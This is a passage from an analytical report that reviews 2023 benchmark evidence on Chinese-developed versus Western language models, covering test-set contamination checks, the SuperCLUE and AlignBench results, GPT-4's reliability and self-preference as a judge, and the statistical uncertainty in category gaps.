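Wei and colleagues also looked for signs that other developers had trained on GSM8K itself. Their method uses a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts a text. If the text has N tokens and the model gave the *i*-th token a probability of p_i just before it came, the loss is

L = −(log p_1 + log p_2 + … + log p_N) / N.

With natural logarithms, a loss of 1.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 37% for the right token, and a loss of 0.4 to about 67%. Models usually predict texts from their training data better than new texts of the same kind, especially if they have seen them several times. The test works as follows:

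1. GSM8K's makers published it in two parts, one for training models and one for testing them. Compute the model's average loss on the training problems, including their solutions.
2. Compute its average loss on the test problems in the same way.
3. Have GPT-4 write new problems in the style of GSM8K, and compute the loss on these as well.
4. Compare the three numbers. For a model that has seen none of the problems, they should be about equal. A much lower loss on the training part than on the test part suggests that the model trained on the training part. A much lower loss on the test part than on the new problems suggests that the test questions leaked.

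The table lists the results, starting with the largest difference between the test and training parts.

| Model | Training part | Test part | New problems | Test minus training | Test minus new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | 0.42 | 1.03 | 1.14 | 0.61 | −0.11 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 0.43 | −0.03 |
| Aquila2-34B | 0.39 | 0.78 | 1.29 | 0.39 | −0.51 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 0.72 | 1.09 | 1.12 | 0.37 | −0.03 |
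| ChatGLM3-6B | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| InternLM-20B | 1.09 | 1.20 | 1.19 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| InternLM-7B | 1.12 | 1.21 | 1.27 | 0.09 | −0.06 |
| Skywork-13B | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| MOSS-7B | 1.52 | 1.51 | 1.49 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Baichuan-13B | 1.42 | 1.41 | 1.37 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 1.42 | 1.41 | 1.36 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| Xverse-13B | 1.43 | 1.42 | 1.39 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
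| LLaMA-13B | 1.42 | 1.41 | 1.36 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.33 | −0.01 | 0.03 |

Baichuan2-7B and LLaMA-13B have identical numbers in every column. This may be a copying error, so the row for Baichuan2-7B deserves little weight.

Five Chinese-developed models predicted the training part of GSM8K much better than the test part. Wei and colleagues conclude that these models may have been trained heavily on the training part or on similar data. Using the training part this way is legitimate, since it exists to train models, but it makes a model's GSM8K score hard to compare with that of a model not trained on it. Baichuan-13B, which showed no sign of such training, scored 26.6% on GSM8K, while its successor, Baichuan2-13B, which did, scored 52.8%.

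Only Aquila2-34B, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, shows strong signs that test problems leaked into its training data. Its loss was 0.51 lower on the test problems than on the new ones. The next largest difference of this kind, Qwen-14B's 0.11, can be explained by writing style. The same people wrote GSM8K's training and test problems, whereas GPT-4 wrote the new ones. A model that has learned the human writers' style from the training problems will therefore predict the test problems a little better, even if it has never seen them. Style can hardly explain Aquila2's result, because Qwen-14B showed even stronger signs of having been trained on the training problems and still had a far smaller difference.

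The method needs the probability of every token in a text, so outsiders can use it on downloadable models but not on a chatbot that returns only its answers. It therefore provides no direct evidence about the large ChatGLM2, ERNIE Bot or GPT-4. It also detects training on particular test problems, but not practice on similar ones. Skywork-13B trained on many exercises similar to those in GSM8K and scored 55.8% on that benchmark, the highest of the seven models that Wei and colleagues compared on it, yet its three losses are nearly equal.

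The same report contains some evidence of real ability. Wei and colleagues collected Chinese web texts from after 1 September 2023, too late for the models to have trained on them, and measured how well each model predicted them. Skywork-13B did best, followed by Qwen-14B and Baichuan2-13B, two of the models apparently trained on GSM8K. But Baichuan2-13B predicted these texts only slightly better than Baichuan-13B did, although its GSM8K score was twice as high. Predicting web pages is a poor test of arithmetic, so some of its gain in mathematics may still be real.

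### The same questions in other words

A model that has learned a subject should be able to answer a rephrased question. Liu and colleagues tested this with six small Chinese-developed chat models on M3KE, the collection of more than 20,000 exam questions from May 2023. The first ChatGLM-6B came out before M3KE, and the other five models came out after it. The researchers shuffled the four options in one version of the test. In another, they had GPT-4 rewrite the question but kept the options in order. In a third, they showed only the options, without the question, reasoning that a model that had memorized the test might still recognize the right one.

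The table gives the accuracy in each version, as an unweighted average of the four subject groups in the paper.

| Model | Original | Options shuffled | Question rewritten | Question removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM-6B | 31.8 | 29.4 | 31.4 | 27.4 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 48.3 | 47.9 | 37.7 | 27.6 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 50.6 | 48.6 | 36.3 | 27.1 |
| InternLM-7B | 53.7 | 50.7 | 40.9 | 27.5 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 52.3 | 46.3 | 30.0 | 25.5 |
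| Qwen-7B | 54.0 | 50.3 | 39.1 | 28.1 |

Without the question, all six models scored close to the 25% that guessing would give, so they had not simply memorized which options were right. They had not memorized the answer letters either, since shuffling the options lowered most models' scores by only a few points.

Rewriting the question lowered scores far more. The five newer models lost between 11 and 22 points, or about 45% to 82% of their advantage over guessing. ChatGLM2-6B scored 16.5 points higher than its predecessor from March on the original questions, but only 6.3 points higher on the rewritten ones. By this measure, more than half of this improvement depended on the exact wording of the questions.

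GPT-4 may have made some questions unanswerable by dropping a detail or blurring a technical term while rewriting them. But it would have had to do this to roughly six in ten questions to account for the whole loss of ChatGLM2-6B's lead, which seems unlikely. A bigger problem is that Liu and colleagues tested no Western models. If GPT-4 or LLaMA had lost as much on the rewritten questions, the result would show a weakness of language models in general, and the capability gap might have stayed the same.

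Liu and colleagues also deliberately contaminated a model by training the first ChatGLM-6B on M3KE questions, in steps from 20% of them to all of them. It generally still scored below ChatGLM2-6B and ChatGLM3-6B on the same questions, though it came close and overtook ChatGLM2-6B at some educational levels. This suggests that leaked questions alone don't explain the later versions' scores, but the evidence is modest because a short round of extra training may have a different effect from including the same questions in the main training.

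In another experiment, Liu and colleagues showed the three ChatGLM models part of a question and asked them to complete it. The newer versions reproduced more of the original text. They may have seen the questions before, or they may just have been better at following the instruction. In the first attempts, models answered the question instead of completing it, so Liu and colleagues added solved examples. The newer versions still reproduced more.

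Together, these experiments suggest that the small Chinese-developed models improved in 2023, but by less than their exam scores indicate. The evidence for heavy training on exam-style questions is stronger than the evidence for widespread leaks of test questions.

### Contamination in Western models

Western developers trained on benchmark data too. OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 technical report that it had included part of GSM8K's training problems in the model's training data. Wei and colleagues suspected much the same practice in Qwen and Baichuan2. *CLEVA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers had described test questions appearing in training data as early as 2020.

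Two comparisons suggest that contamination inflated the scores of Chinese-developed models more than those of Western models. The loss test covered two Western models, Meta's LLaMA-13B and LLaMA2-13B, and found no sign that either had trained on GSM8K. In the GAOKAO-Bench check with questions from the 2023 exam, GPT-4's score fell less than those of the four small Chinese-developed models, though differences in the exams' difficulty could account for this.

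The evidence is thin, however, because both LLaMA models come from one company, and several Chinese-developed models, such as MOSS and Xverse-13B, showed just as little sign of leaked test questions. There is also reason to expect a difference on Chinese exams, since a developer in China had much to gain from a high rank on C-Eval, whereas Meta and OpenAI were not competing for one.

### New questions for each round

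CLEVA, a testing platform from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, aimed to prevent contamination rather than detect it afterward. Li and colleagues considered secret answers, as on C-Eval, insufficient because a small test set could still easily end up in the enormous amounts of text used to train models. Testing models handed over by developers would be safer, but many developers refuse because they regard the parameters as trade secrets. CLEVA therefore needs only API access, and its own staff rather than the developers control the questions and prompts.

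CLEVA has about 370,000 test items for 31 tasks, and its team newly collected 34% of them. Some come from professional annotators and others from programs that generate reasoning problems. Each test has about four different prompts on average, and CLEVA reports how much the results vary among them, so developers cannot quietly choose the best one. These prompts and small variations in wording expand the collection to more than 9 million queries. Each leaderboard round uses a different sample, which must be large enough to give at least a 70% chance of ranking any two models correctly.

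CLEVA's first evaluation covered 23 models and used 6.43% of its data. GPT-4 had the highest win rate for accuracy, which is the probability of beating a randomly chosen other model on a randomly chosen task. Other models that could not be downloaded came next, well ahead of the downloadable ones. GPT-4 also led, then, on a test with many new questions and the same procedure for every model, but win rates do not show how many points separated it from the best Chinese-developed model.

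CLEVA's protection is incomplete. About two thirds of its items come from existing public datasets, and drawing a new sample of these does not help if a model has trained on all of them. A 70% chance of ranking two models correctly leaves up to a 30% chance of ranking them in the wrong order, which matters when the models are close. A developer that provides an API can also record the questions it receives, so each round of testing reveals part of the collection. Several members of the team later built a successor for both Chinese and English. Li, Wong and colleagues describe it in *C2LEVA* as free of contamination across its 22 tasks.

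In July 2025 the C-Eval team stopped maintaining the leaderboard and released the previously secret test set so that anyone could run the full exam. Developers of newer models can now include the whole test set in their training data, by accident or on purpose.

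## Open-ended answers judged by GPT-4

Exam scores give little indication of whether a model can write a useful answer. SuperCLUE (Xu et al., July 2023) tested eleven models on the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. GPT-4 led the best Chinese-developed model, MiniMax, by 10 points on the multiple-choice questions and by almost 37 on the open-ended ones. The larger gap is based on GPT-4's own judgments of the open-ended answers.

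### How the test worked

Xu and colleagues built and ran the test in five steps:

1. They looked at what people asked on SuperCLUE's voting website and sorted the questions into ten categories, such as small talk, calculation and safety.
2. For each category they chose 30 open-ended questions and wrote a follow-up to each one. This gave 300 first questions and 300 follow-ups.
3. They had GPT-3.5 turn each first question into a closed-ended one with four options. Teams of three people then checked and corrected the results in three rounds.
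4. They gave the models all the questions without solved examples. In the closed-ended format the models had to reply with a single letter.
5. They had GPT-4 compare each open-ended answer with ChatGPT's. For follow-ups GPT-4 also saw the first exchange, but had to judge mainly the second answer.

OpenAI's models therefore had several roles. GPT-4 was both a contestant and the judge, ChatGPT was everyone's opponent, and GPT-3.5 drafted the multiple-choice options.

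The last three columns show win-and-tie rates against ChatGPT, in percent.

| Model | Closed-ended, accuracy | All open-ended | First questions | Follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 70.67 | 94.64 | 94.52 | 94.87 |
| Claude-instant | 64.33 | 69.51 | 69.62 | 69.36 |
| MiniMax | 60.67 | 57.94 | 65.32 | 47.34 |
| ERNIE Bot | 56.67 | 50.48 | 57.09 | 41.70 |
| SparkDesk | 55.67 | 48.87 | 59.52 | 32.64 |
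| ChatGLM-130B | 57.24 | 42.46 | 51.19 | 30.14 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 57.67 | 36.50 | 42.33 | 30.67 |
| 360 Brain | 56.38 | 23.93 | 28.91 | 18.42 |
| Ziya-13B | 56.67 | 22.04 | 29.05 | 14.12 |
| MOSS | 41.00 | 21.14 | 27.00 | 15.20 |
| RWKV-world-7B | 19.67 | 12.45 | 17.17 | 6.64 |

Claude-instant is a lighter version of Anthropic's Claude. The Chinese research institute IDEA built Ziya-13B on Meta's LLaMA. RWKV-world-7B is a small open model trained on more than 100 languages, and Xu and colleagues don't count it among the Chinese-oriented models.

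On the closed-ended questions, GPT-4 got 212 of 300 right and MiniMax 182. Correcting for guessing widens the gap from 10 points to about 13. With only 300 questions, chance could shift the 10-point gap by 7 or 8 points either way, so GPT-4 was very probably ahead, but the size of its lead is uncertain. Chance matters much less for the 36.7-point gap on the open-ended questions.

Many comparisons are missing from the open-ended results. The published percentages fit 600 comparisons for ChatGLM2-6B, but only about 504 for MiniMax and 448 for GPT-4. Only 207 of MiniMax's 300 follow-ups and 156 of GPT-4's seem to have been counted. The paper gives no reason. If the comparisons are missing at random, the published rates are little affected, but if harder conversations failed more often, the rates could be too high or too low. The missing follow-ups also give MiniMax's better results on first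 questions more weight in its total. If first questions and follow-ups had equal weight, its total would be 56.3%, and the gap to GPT-4 would be 38 points.

The paper's text disagrees with its own tables in several places:

- It calls MiniMax the second-best model overall, but Claude-instant scored higher in both formats.
- It puts seven of the eight Chinese-oriented models between 55% and 60% on closed-ended questions. The table has six in that range, with MiniMax just above it and MOSS far below.
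- It gives the range of these models on open-ended questions as 12.50% to 41.48%. In the table it is 21.14% to 57.94%.
- It describes GPT-4's closed-ended lead over MiniMax as more than ten points, although it is exactly ten.

Some of these sentences may date from an earlier round of results. The tables are the safer source because their totals match the detailed results for each category.

### Follow-up questions

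GPT-4 scored near 95% on both first questions and follow-ups, while MiniMax fell from 65.32% to 47.34%, widening the gap between them from 29 points to 48. All the other Chinese-developed models also fell, by 10 points (360 Brain) to 27 points (SparkDesk). Claude-instant's score hardly changed.

Chinese-developed models may have been worse at keeping track of a conversation. A follow-up also builds on the first answer, so one mistake can easily lead to another. But a win-and-tie rate against ChatGPT also falls if ChatGPT does better, and there is some evidence that it did better on follow-ups. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had people compare six models on MT-bench, a set of 80 English questions, each with a follow-up. GPT-3.5 and Claude did better on the follow-ups than on the first questions.

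Even if ChatGPT's improvement explains part of the drop, the Chinese-developed models lost ground to all three American models. A single-question test would not have shown this, nor would the exams, which include no follow-up questions about the model's own answers.

### Why twice the win rate is not twice the capability

GPT-4's win rate was 1.6 times MiniMax's over all the open-ended questions and 2.0 times MiniMax's on the follow-ups, though neither ratio measures how much more capable GPT-4 was. Xu and colleagues write that GPT-4 achieved almost twice MiniMax's win rate on the open-ended questions, which is true of the follow-ups but not of the full set.

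A comparison records only which answer is better, so GPT-4's win rate against ChatGPT would be 100% whether its answers were always slightly better or always far better. The apparent gap also depends on which outcome is counted. GPT-4 lost 5.4% of its comparisons and MiniMax lost 42.1%, so the same data could support the headline that MiniMax lost almost eight times as often.

The ratio also depends on the opponent. The Elo formula gives a rough idea of what would have happened with a different one, if one treats the published rates as expected scores:

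| Opponent | GPT-4 | MiniMax | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 Elo points weaker than ChatGPT | 98% | 81% | 1.2 |
| ChatGPT | 95% | 58% | 1.6 |
| 200 Elo points stronger than ChatGPT | 85% | 30% | 2.8 |

The two models are equally far apart in Elo points in all three rows. Only the yardstick changes.

Counting ties as wins shifts every figure in the open-ended columns. If a share *t* of the comparisons are ties, a model exactly as good as ChatGPT has a win-and-tie rate of

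R = (1 + t) / 2.

MiniMax, at 57.94%, therefore beat ChatGPT more often than it lost only if fewer than about 16% of its comparisons were ties. For ERNIE Bot, at 50.48%, the limit is 1%, so it almost certainly lost more often than it won. The paper does not report the number of ties.

If GPT-4 and MiniMax each tied 20% of the time, counting only outright wins would give them 74.6% and 37.9%. The gap would stay at 36.7 points, but the ratio would rise from 1.6 to 2.0. If GPT-4 tied 10% of the time and MiniMax 30%, the gap would widen to 56.7 points.

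The judge's inconsistency can add ties. Zheng and colleagues recommend showing the judge each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders, and recording a tie if the verdict changes. Xu and colleagues report that they reduced the effect of order but don't explain how. If they used this method, every pair on which GPT-4's verdict changed counted in favor of the tested model.

### The same questions in two formats

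GPT-4 answered 12 of the 30 logic questions correctly (40%) in the closed-ended format, but its win-and-tie rate on the open-ended versions of the same questions was 100%. These results are compatible because the first measures accuracy against an answer key, while the second means only that GPT-4, acting as judge, never rated its own answer below ChatGPT's.

For example, suppose GPT-4 solves 12 of the 30 problems and ChatGPT solves 6 of those 12 and no others. A perfect judge would give GPT-4 six wins, on the problems that only it solved. The other 24 would be ties, 6 because both models were right and 18 because both were wrong. GPT-4 would have a win-and-tie rate of 100% even though it solved only 40% of the problems.

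GPT-4 may also have done better in the open-ended format because it could write out its reasoning instead of giving only a letter. SuperCLUE did not measure how many of the open-ended answers were correct, so the size of any such effect is unknown. Claude-instant got 14 of the 30 closed-ended logic questions right, two more than GPT-4, but its win-and-tie rate on the open-ended versions was only 62%.

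Xu and colleagues also tested whether the two formats rank the Chinese-oriented models similarly. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The correlation between the closed-ended questions and the first open-ended ones was 0.515, with a p-value of 0.19, so unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least this strong by chance about one time in five. The researchers conclude that closed-ended questions cannot fully reflect how well a model does in open conversation.

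That conclusion may be right, but eight models are too few to show that the formats are unrelated. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.30 to 0.89, so the data are consistent with anything from a weak negative correlation to a very strong positive one. With eight models, only a correlation above roughly 0.7 would have been statistically significant.

The result also depends heavily on SparkDesk, which ranked second from the bottom of the eight models on closed-ended questions and second from the top on open-ended ones. Without it, the correlation is 0.81. SparkDesk's low closed-ended rank means little, because it scored only 2 points below second-ranked ChatGLM2-6B, and chance can move a score on 300 questions by more than 5 points. Including GPT-4, Claude-instant and RWKV-world-7B also raises the correlation, to about 0.82. The two formats agree well on large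 differences between models. But the closed-ended test could not separate six models that all scored between 55% and 58%, although their win-and-tie rates on the first open-ended questions ranged from 29% to 60%.

Better evidence that the formats measure partly different things comes from Zheng and colleagues, who trained LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 selected conversations. Its average score from GPT-4 on MT-bench rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, while its accuracy on the multiple-choice exam MMLU rose only from 35.2% to 37.3%. The model had learned to write the kind of answers that GPT-4 rates highly without learning much more about the exam subjects. Conversely, training a model on exam exercises can raise its exam scores without a similar rise in GPT-4's ratings. Xu and colleagues also see the formats as complementary, and found that combining them tracked users' votes better than using either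 one alone.

### How well GPT-4 judges

To check GPT-4's judgments, Xu and colleagues had people compare some of the same answers with ChatGPT's. They report a "high agreement of 80%" between GPT-4 and the human raters, but this figure is a correlation between the models' average win rates under the two kinds of judge, not the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 and a person chose the same answer. They do not state how many answers or raters the check included.

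A correlation of this kind shows that GPT-4 and people ranked the models similarly, but it reveals little about the size of the gaps between the models. The correlation would be perfect even if GPT-4 had doubled every difference that people saw.

Zheng and colleagues measured agreement on single verdicts using 58 human judges, most of them graduate students. On MT-bench's first-turn questions, GPT-4 agreed with a human judge 85% of the time when both chose a winner, while two human judges agreed 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random choice. GPT-4 therefore agreed with human judges about as often as they agreed with each other, at least in English.

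However, this agreement varied from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. GPT-4's verdicts are therefore probably more reliable for MOSS, which was much weaker than ChatGPT, than for MiniMax and ERNIE Bot, which were close to it. The capability gap depends on MiniMax and ERNIE Bot because they were the strongest Chinese-developed models.

Zheng and colleagues also tested three specific weaknesses:

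- **Order:** They showed GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers in both orders. It gave consistent verdicts for 65% of the pairs and usually favored the first answer in the rest.
- **Length:** They padded 23 answers by repeating a list in other words. GPT-4 preferred the padded version in 8.7% of cases, compared with 91.3% for both GPT-3.5 and Claude.
- **Mathematics:** GPT-4 accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 judgments, even on some problems it could solve when asked separately. The number fell to 6 when it had to solve the problem before judging, and to 3 when the prompt included a reference answer.

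Xu and colleagues say they reduced all three problems but give no details. In their one published example, the riddle about the returning ball, GPT-4's verdict mentions a "reference answer", which suggests that the prompt contained one. In Zheng and colleagues' method, the judge itself writes the reference answer in advance. If Xu and colleagues did the same, the judge compared GPT-4's answers with ChatGPT's using another GPT-4 answer as the model solution. That would have given GPT-4 a considerable advantage, especially in logic and calculation, where it never lost. It is unclear from the paper whether this happened.

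### Does GPT-4 favor its own answers?

If GPT-4 overrates its own answers as a judge, its score would be inflated. If it overrates answers from OpenAI's models in general, the Chinese-developed models would also score too low, because their answers were compared with ChatGPT's. Both biases would widen the measured gap.

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when GPT-4 judged the answers than when people did. GPT-3.5 did not favor itself, and the researchers considered their data too limited to show a real bias.

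*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) tested eight models as judges, using a larger set of human votes from an English-language website. GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5% of cases when they had preferred its own answer, but in only 42.5% when they had preferred the other model's. This 52-point difference was the largest among the eight judges.

This apparent bias had only a small effect on GPT-4's overall win rate. In 2,238 comparisons between an answer from GPT-4 and one from another model, people chose GPT-4's answer 1,960 times (87.6%), and GPT-4 chose its own 2,012 times (89.9%). Measured against the human choices, GPT-4 wrongly favored itself 160 times and the other model 108 times, so its net gain was only 2.3 percentage points.

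In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) dispute how much of such a difference is self-preference. A judge often makes mistakes on questions that it could not answer well itself, whoever wrote the answers. To control for this, they took questions on which the judge's own answer was the worse of two, replaced it with an equally unsuccessful answer from another model, and measured how much the judge's preference changed. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained. On summaries of news articles, GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points less likely to choose its own inferior summary than another model's. This is evidence against a general self-preference in GPT-4, but it comes from one kind of task and fewer than 200 of GPT-4's summaries.

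Not all models favor their own answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 newer models compare answers of about equal quality. Eight favored their own answers, nine favored those of other models, and three showed no clear preference. DeepSeek-V3.2 strongly favored its own answers, while the earlier DeepSeek-V3-0324 was almost neutral, so a result for one version of a judge may not apply to the next. The study did not test GPT-4.

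The evidence that judges favor related models is more consistent. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to other models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested two American families, Llama and Gemma, and two Chinese ones, Qwen and Yi. To separate bias from quality, they compared how different judges rated the same family's answers. Each family got more support from its own judge than from the other three, with gaps ranging from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. The gap was 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi, so a Chinese-developed judge would probably have been biased too.

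Familiarity may explain much of this. Most of the judges that Wataoka and colleagues could examine preferred text that was easy for them to predict, whether or not they had written it. In Awuni and colleagues' data, controlling for predictability reduced the family effect by 61%. Predictability may not be the whole explanation, because *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that judges still favored their own work on a coding test when the comparison included only highly predictable answers.

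These studies allow a rough estimate of how far bias could have distorted SuperCLUE's result. Suppose GPT-4 as judge gave ChatGPT an extra 8.4 points against MiniMax, the largest family effect that Awuni and colleagues found, and gave itself an extra 10 points against ChatGPT, the figure from Zheng and colleagues. Removing both would cut the open-ended gap from 36.7 points to about 18. This correction is probably too large, since the votes that Wataoka and colleagues analyzed imply a gain of only 2.3 points for GPT-4's own answers. But most of the evidence comes from English questions and other judges, and the estimate leaves out any effect of a reference answer written by GPT-4. GPT-4's lead over MiniMax is much more certain than the size of that lead, because GPT-4 also led on the closed-ended questions, which were graded with an answer key instead of a judge.

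## How the gap differed between kinds of task

GPT-4 led MiniMax by almost 37 points overall on SuperCLUE's open-ended questions, which covered ten categories. The lead ranged from 15 points in role-playing to 68 in calculation. The pattern varied between Chinese-developed models. ERNIE Bot came closest to GPT-4 in logic, where MiniMax was 65 points behind.

### SuperCLUE's ten categories

Xu and colleagues report each model's win-and-tie rate against ChatGPT in each category, again with GPT-4 as judge. Semantic understanding means grasping a text and extracting information from it. Contextual dialogue means staying consistent with earlier parts of a conversation. Generation covers articles, stories, poems and advertising copy, and role-playing means speaking and behaving like a given character. The table combines results from first questions and follow-ups. All figures are percentages or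 percentage points, and the leads are calculated from unrounded rates.

| Kind of task | GPT-4 | Best Chinese-developed model | GPT-4's lead over it | GPT-4's lead over MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 100.0 | MiniMax, 85.4 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| Safety | 95.1 | MiniMax, 77.6 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| Small talk | 97.3 | MiniMax, 78.0 | 19.3 | 19.3 |
| Semantic understanding | 80.0 | MiniMax, 55.4 | 24.6 | 24.6 |
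| Generation | 100.0 | SparkDesk, 71.8 | 28.2 | 30.8 |
| Logic | 100.0 | ERNIE Bot, 70.6 | 29.4 | 65.2 |
| Knowledge | 87.8 | MiniMax, 57.4 | 30.4 | 30.4 |
| Contextual dialogue | 93.2 | SparkDesk, 60.0 | 33.2 | 33.6 |
| Calculation | 100.0 | ERNIE Bot, 60.3 | 39.7 | 67.8 |
| Code | 97.9 | ERNIE Bot, 53.2 | 44.7 | 60.7 |

GPT-4 scored at least 80% in every category and 100% in four, so the gaps differ mainly because the Chinese-developed models did better against ChatGPT in some categories than in others. A 65-point lead in logic means MiniMax lost 65% of its logic comparisons with ChatGPT.

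Across the ten categories, the lead averages 36 points over MiniMax and 28 points over the best Chinese-developed model in each category. The smaller figure combines the strengths of several models, including MiniMax in chat, SparkDesk in writing and ERNIE Bot in calculation, which no single model had. A user could have come close to this combined performance by switching between chatbots, but only by knowing in advance which was best for each task. Xu and colleagues similarly propose supplementing MiniMax with ChatGLM2-6B, which beat it in logic and calculation.

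Picking the best of eight models in each category also inflates the top score through luck. If eight equally good models each had a 60% chance of winning or tying any comparison, and each went through 50 comparisons, the highest of the eight would score about 70% by chance alone. GPT-4 had no such advantage, since it was a single model with one score per category.

MiniMax seems to have been good at conversation and weak at mathematics, but this pattern was not typical. GPT-4's lead over ERNIE Bot was smallest in logic (29 points) and largest in safety (59). ChatGLM2-6B and 360 Brain also had their highest rates in logic. Averaged over all eight Chinese-developed models, GPT-4's lead was between 45 and 60 points in nine categories and 68 in code. Small models increase these averages, which therefore overstate the gap between the best models on each side. Still, the averages suggest that code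 was the only category in which Chinese-developed models in general were unusually weak.

MiniMax's low rate in code comes mostly from follow-up questions. It won or tied 53.3% of the first coding questions, the same share as ERNIE Bot, but only 14.3% of the follow-ups, compared with ERNIE Bot's 52.9%.

The best Chinese-developed model beat Claude-instant in four of the ten categories: role-playing, knowledge, logic and generation. In generation, Claude-instant had a rate of 51.1%, behind SparkDesk, MiniMax (69.2%), ERNIE Bot (62.5%) and ChatGLM-130B (52.5%). SparkDesk's lead of 21 points over Claude-instant is about twice its standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation, and MiniMax's lead is a little less certain. On this evidence, the gap in Chinese writing was between GPT-4 and the other models rather than between Western and Chinese companies, although the full version of Claude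 might have done better than Claude-instant.

### What thirty questions can settle

Some of the gaps shrink or reverse on the closed-ended versions of the same questions. Each category has 30 of these questions, and the table gives the number of correct answers.

| Kind of task | GPT-4 | MiniMax | GPT-4's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 21 | 25 | −4 |
| Generation | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Small talk | 20 | 19 | 1 |
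| Knowledge | 21 | 19 | 2 |
| Contextual dialogue | 27 | 25 | 2 |
| Semantic understanding | 25 | 21 | 4 |
| Logic | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Safety | 28 | 24 | 4 |
| Code | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| Calculation | 16 | 7 | 9 |

In role-playing, MiniMax scored 83.3% and GPT-4 70%, although GPT-4 never lost to ChatGPT on the open-ended versions. The two formats test different skills, but the difference is also small enough to be chance. If a model has a probability *p* of answering each of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

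SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

The standard error of a 70% score on 30 questions is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 30) = 0.084, or about 8 points. For MiniMax's 83.3% it is about 7 points. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 11 points. MiniMax led by 13 points, and two equally good models would score at least that far apart roughly one time in five.

That calculation treats the two scores as independent, although both models answered the same questions. The evidence for MiniMax would be strongest if it correctly answered the same 21 questions as GPT-4 and four more. Even then, if each model were equally likely to be right when they disagreed, there would be a one-in-eight chance of the same model being right all four times. Scores of 25 and 21 therefore don't establish that MiniMax was better at this task.

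MiniMax may still have had an advantage in playing Chinese characters. In *RoleEval* (2023), GPT-4's June version correctly answered 73% of the questions about globally known people and fictional characters, but only 56% of those about characters known mainly in China. Role-playing takes more than knowledge of a character, however, and *CharacterBox* (2024) tested it directly in 50 Chinese and 50 English scenes from novels and scripts. GPT-4 Turbo did best in both languages. In the Chinese scenes, Alibaba's later Qwen2.5-14B came close to it and beat GPT-3.5 on several measures.

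The difference between GPT-4 and MiniMax is more than twice its standard error only in code and calculation. These two kinds of task account for 17 of the 30 questions by which GPT-4 led overall. MiniMax answered seven calculation questions correctly, slightly fewer than guessing would give on average.

The open-ended rates are also subject to chance, since most of them rest on 40 to 60 comparisons and have standard errors of 5 to 7 points. These samples are large enough to tell a gap of 15 points in role-playing from one of 45 in code, but too small to rank generation, logic, knowledge and contextual dialogue, where the gaps to the best Chinese-developed model are all between 28 and 33 points.

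A few cells in the published table need special care:

- SparkDesk has a rate of 0% on follow-ups in contextual dialogue. Its combined rate in that category is 60%, the same as its rate on first questions. If it had lost 30 follow-ups, the combined rate would be 30%. The zero therefore marks missing data. SparkDesk's first place in this category is also an artifact, because MiniMax did better on the first questions (66.7%) and lost its lead only through follow-ups that SparkDesk's rate leaves out.
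- GPT-4's 85.7% on follow-ups in small talk fits six out of seven comparisons. One different verdict would have moved it by 14 points.
- MiniMax's 55.6% on follow-ups in generation fits five out of nine.
- Claude-instant answered only 6 of the 30 closed-ended coding questions correctly, fewer than the 7.5 expected from guessing, but won or tied 54% of the open-ended coding comparisons. Format or bad luck probably explains the low score better than ignorance of programming.

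### AlignBench

Four months later, *AlignBench* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2023), a larger test with a different scoring method, found a clearer split between language and reasoning. It used 683 open-ended Chinese questions in eight categories. Some came from an online chat service, and researchers wrote the rest. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 10 instead of comparing two answers. It first assessed qualities that depended on the task, such as creativity in writing or logical coherence in reasoning, then gave an overall grade. It also received a reference answer, which the instructions defined as worth 8 points.

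GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had just released, came first among 17 models with 8.01 points. GPT-4's June version scored 7.53, Zhipu's ChatGLM-Turbo 6.24, Baidu's ERNIE 3.5 6.14 and GPT-3.5 6.08.

| Category | Questions | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 (June) | GPT-3.5 | Best Chinese-developed model | GPT-4 Turbo's lead over it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 112 | 7.80 | 7.56 | 5.68 | ERNIE 3.5, 5.03 | 2.77 |
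| Logical reasoning | 92 | 7.66 | 7.37 | 5.02 | ERNIE 3.5, 5.27 | 2.39 |
| Professional knowledge | 124 | 8.65 | 7.94 | 6.77 | ChatGLM-Turbo, 7.24 | 1.41 |
| Basic language tasks | 68 | 7.99 | 7.81 | 6.71 | Qwen-14B, 6.90 | 1.09 |
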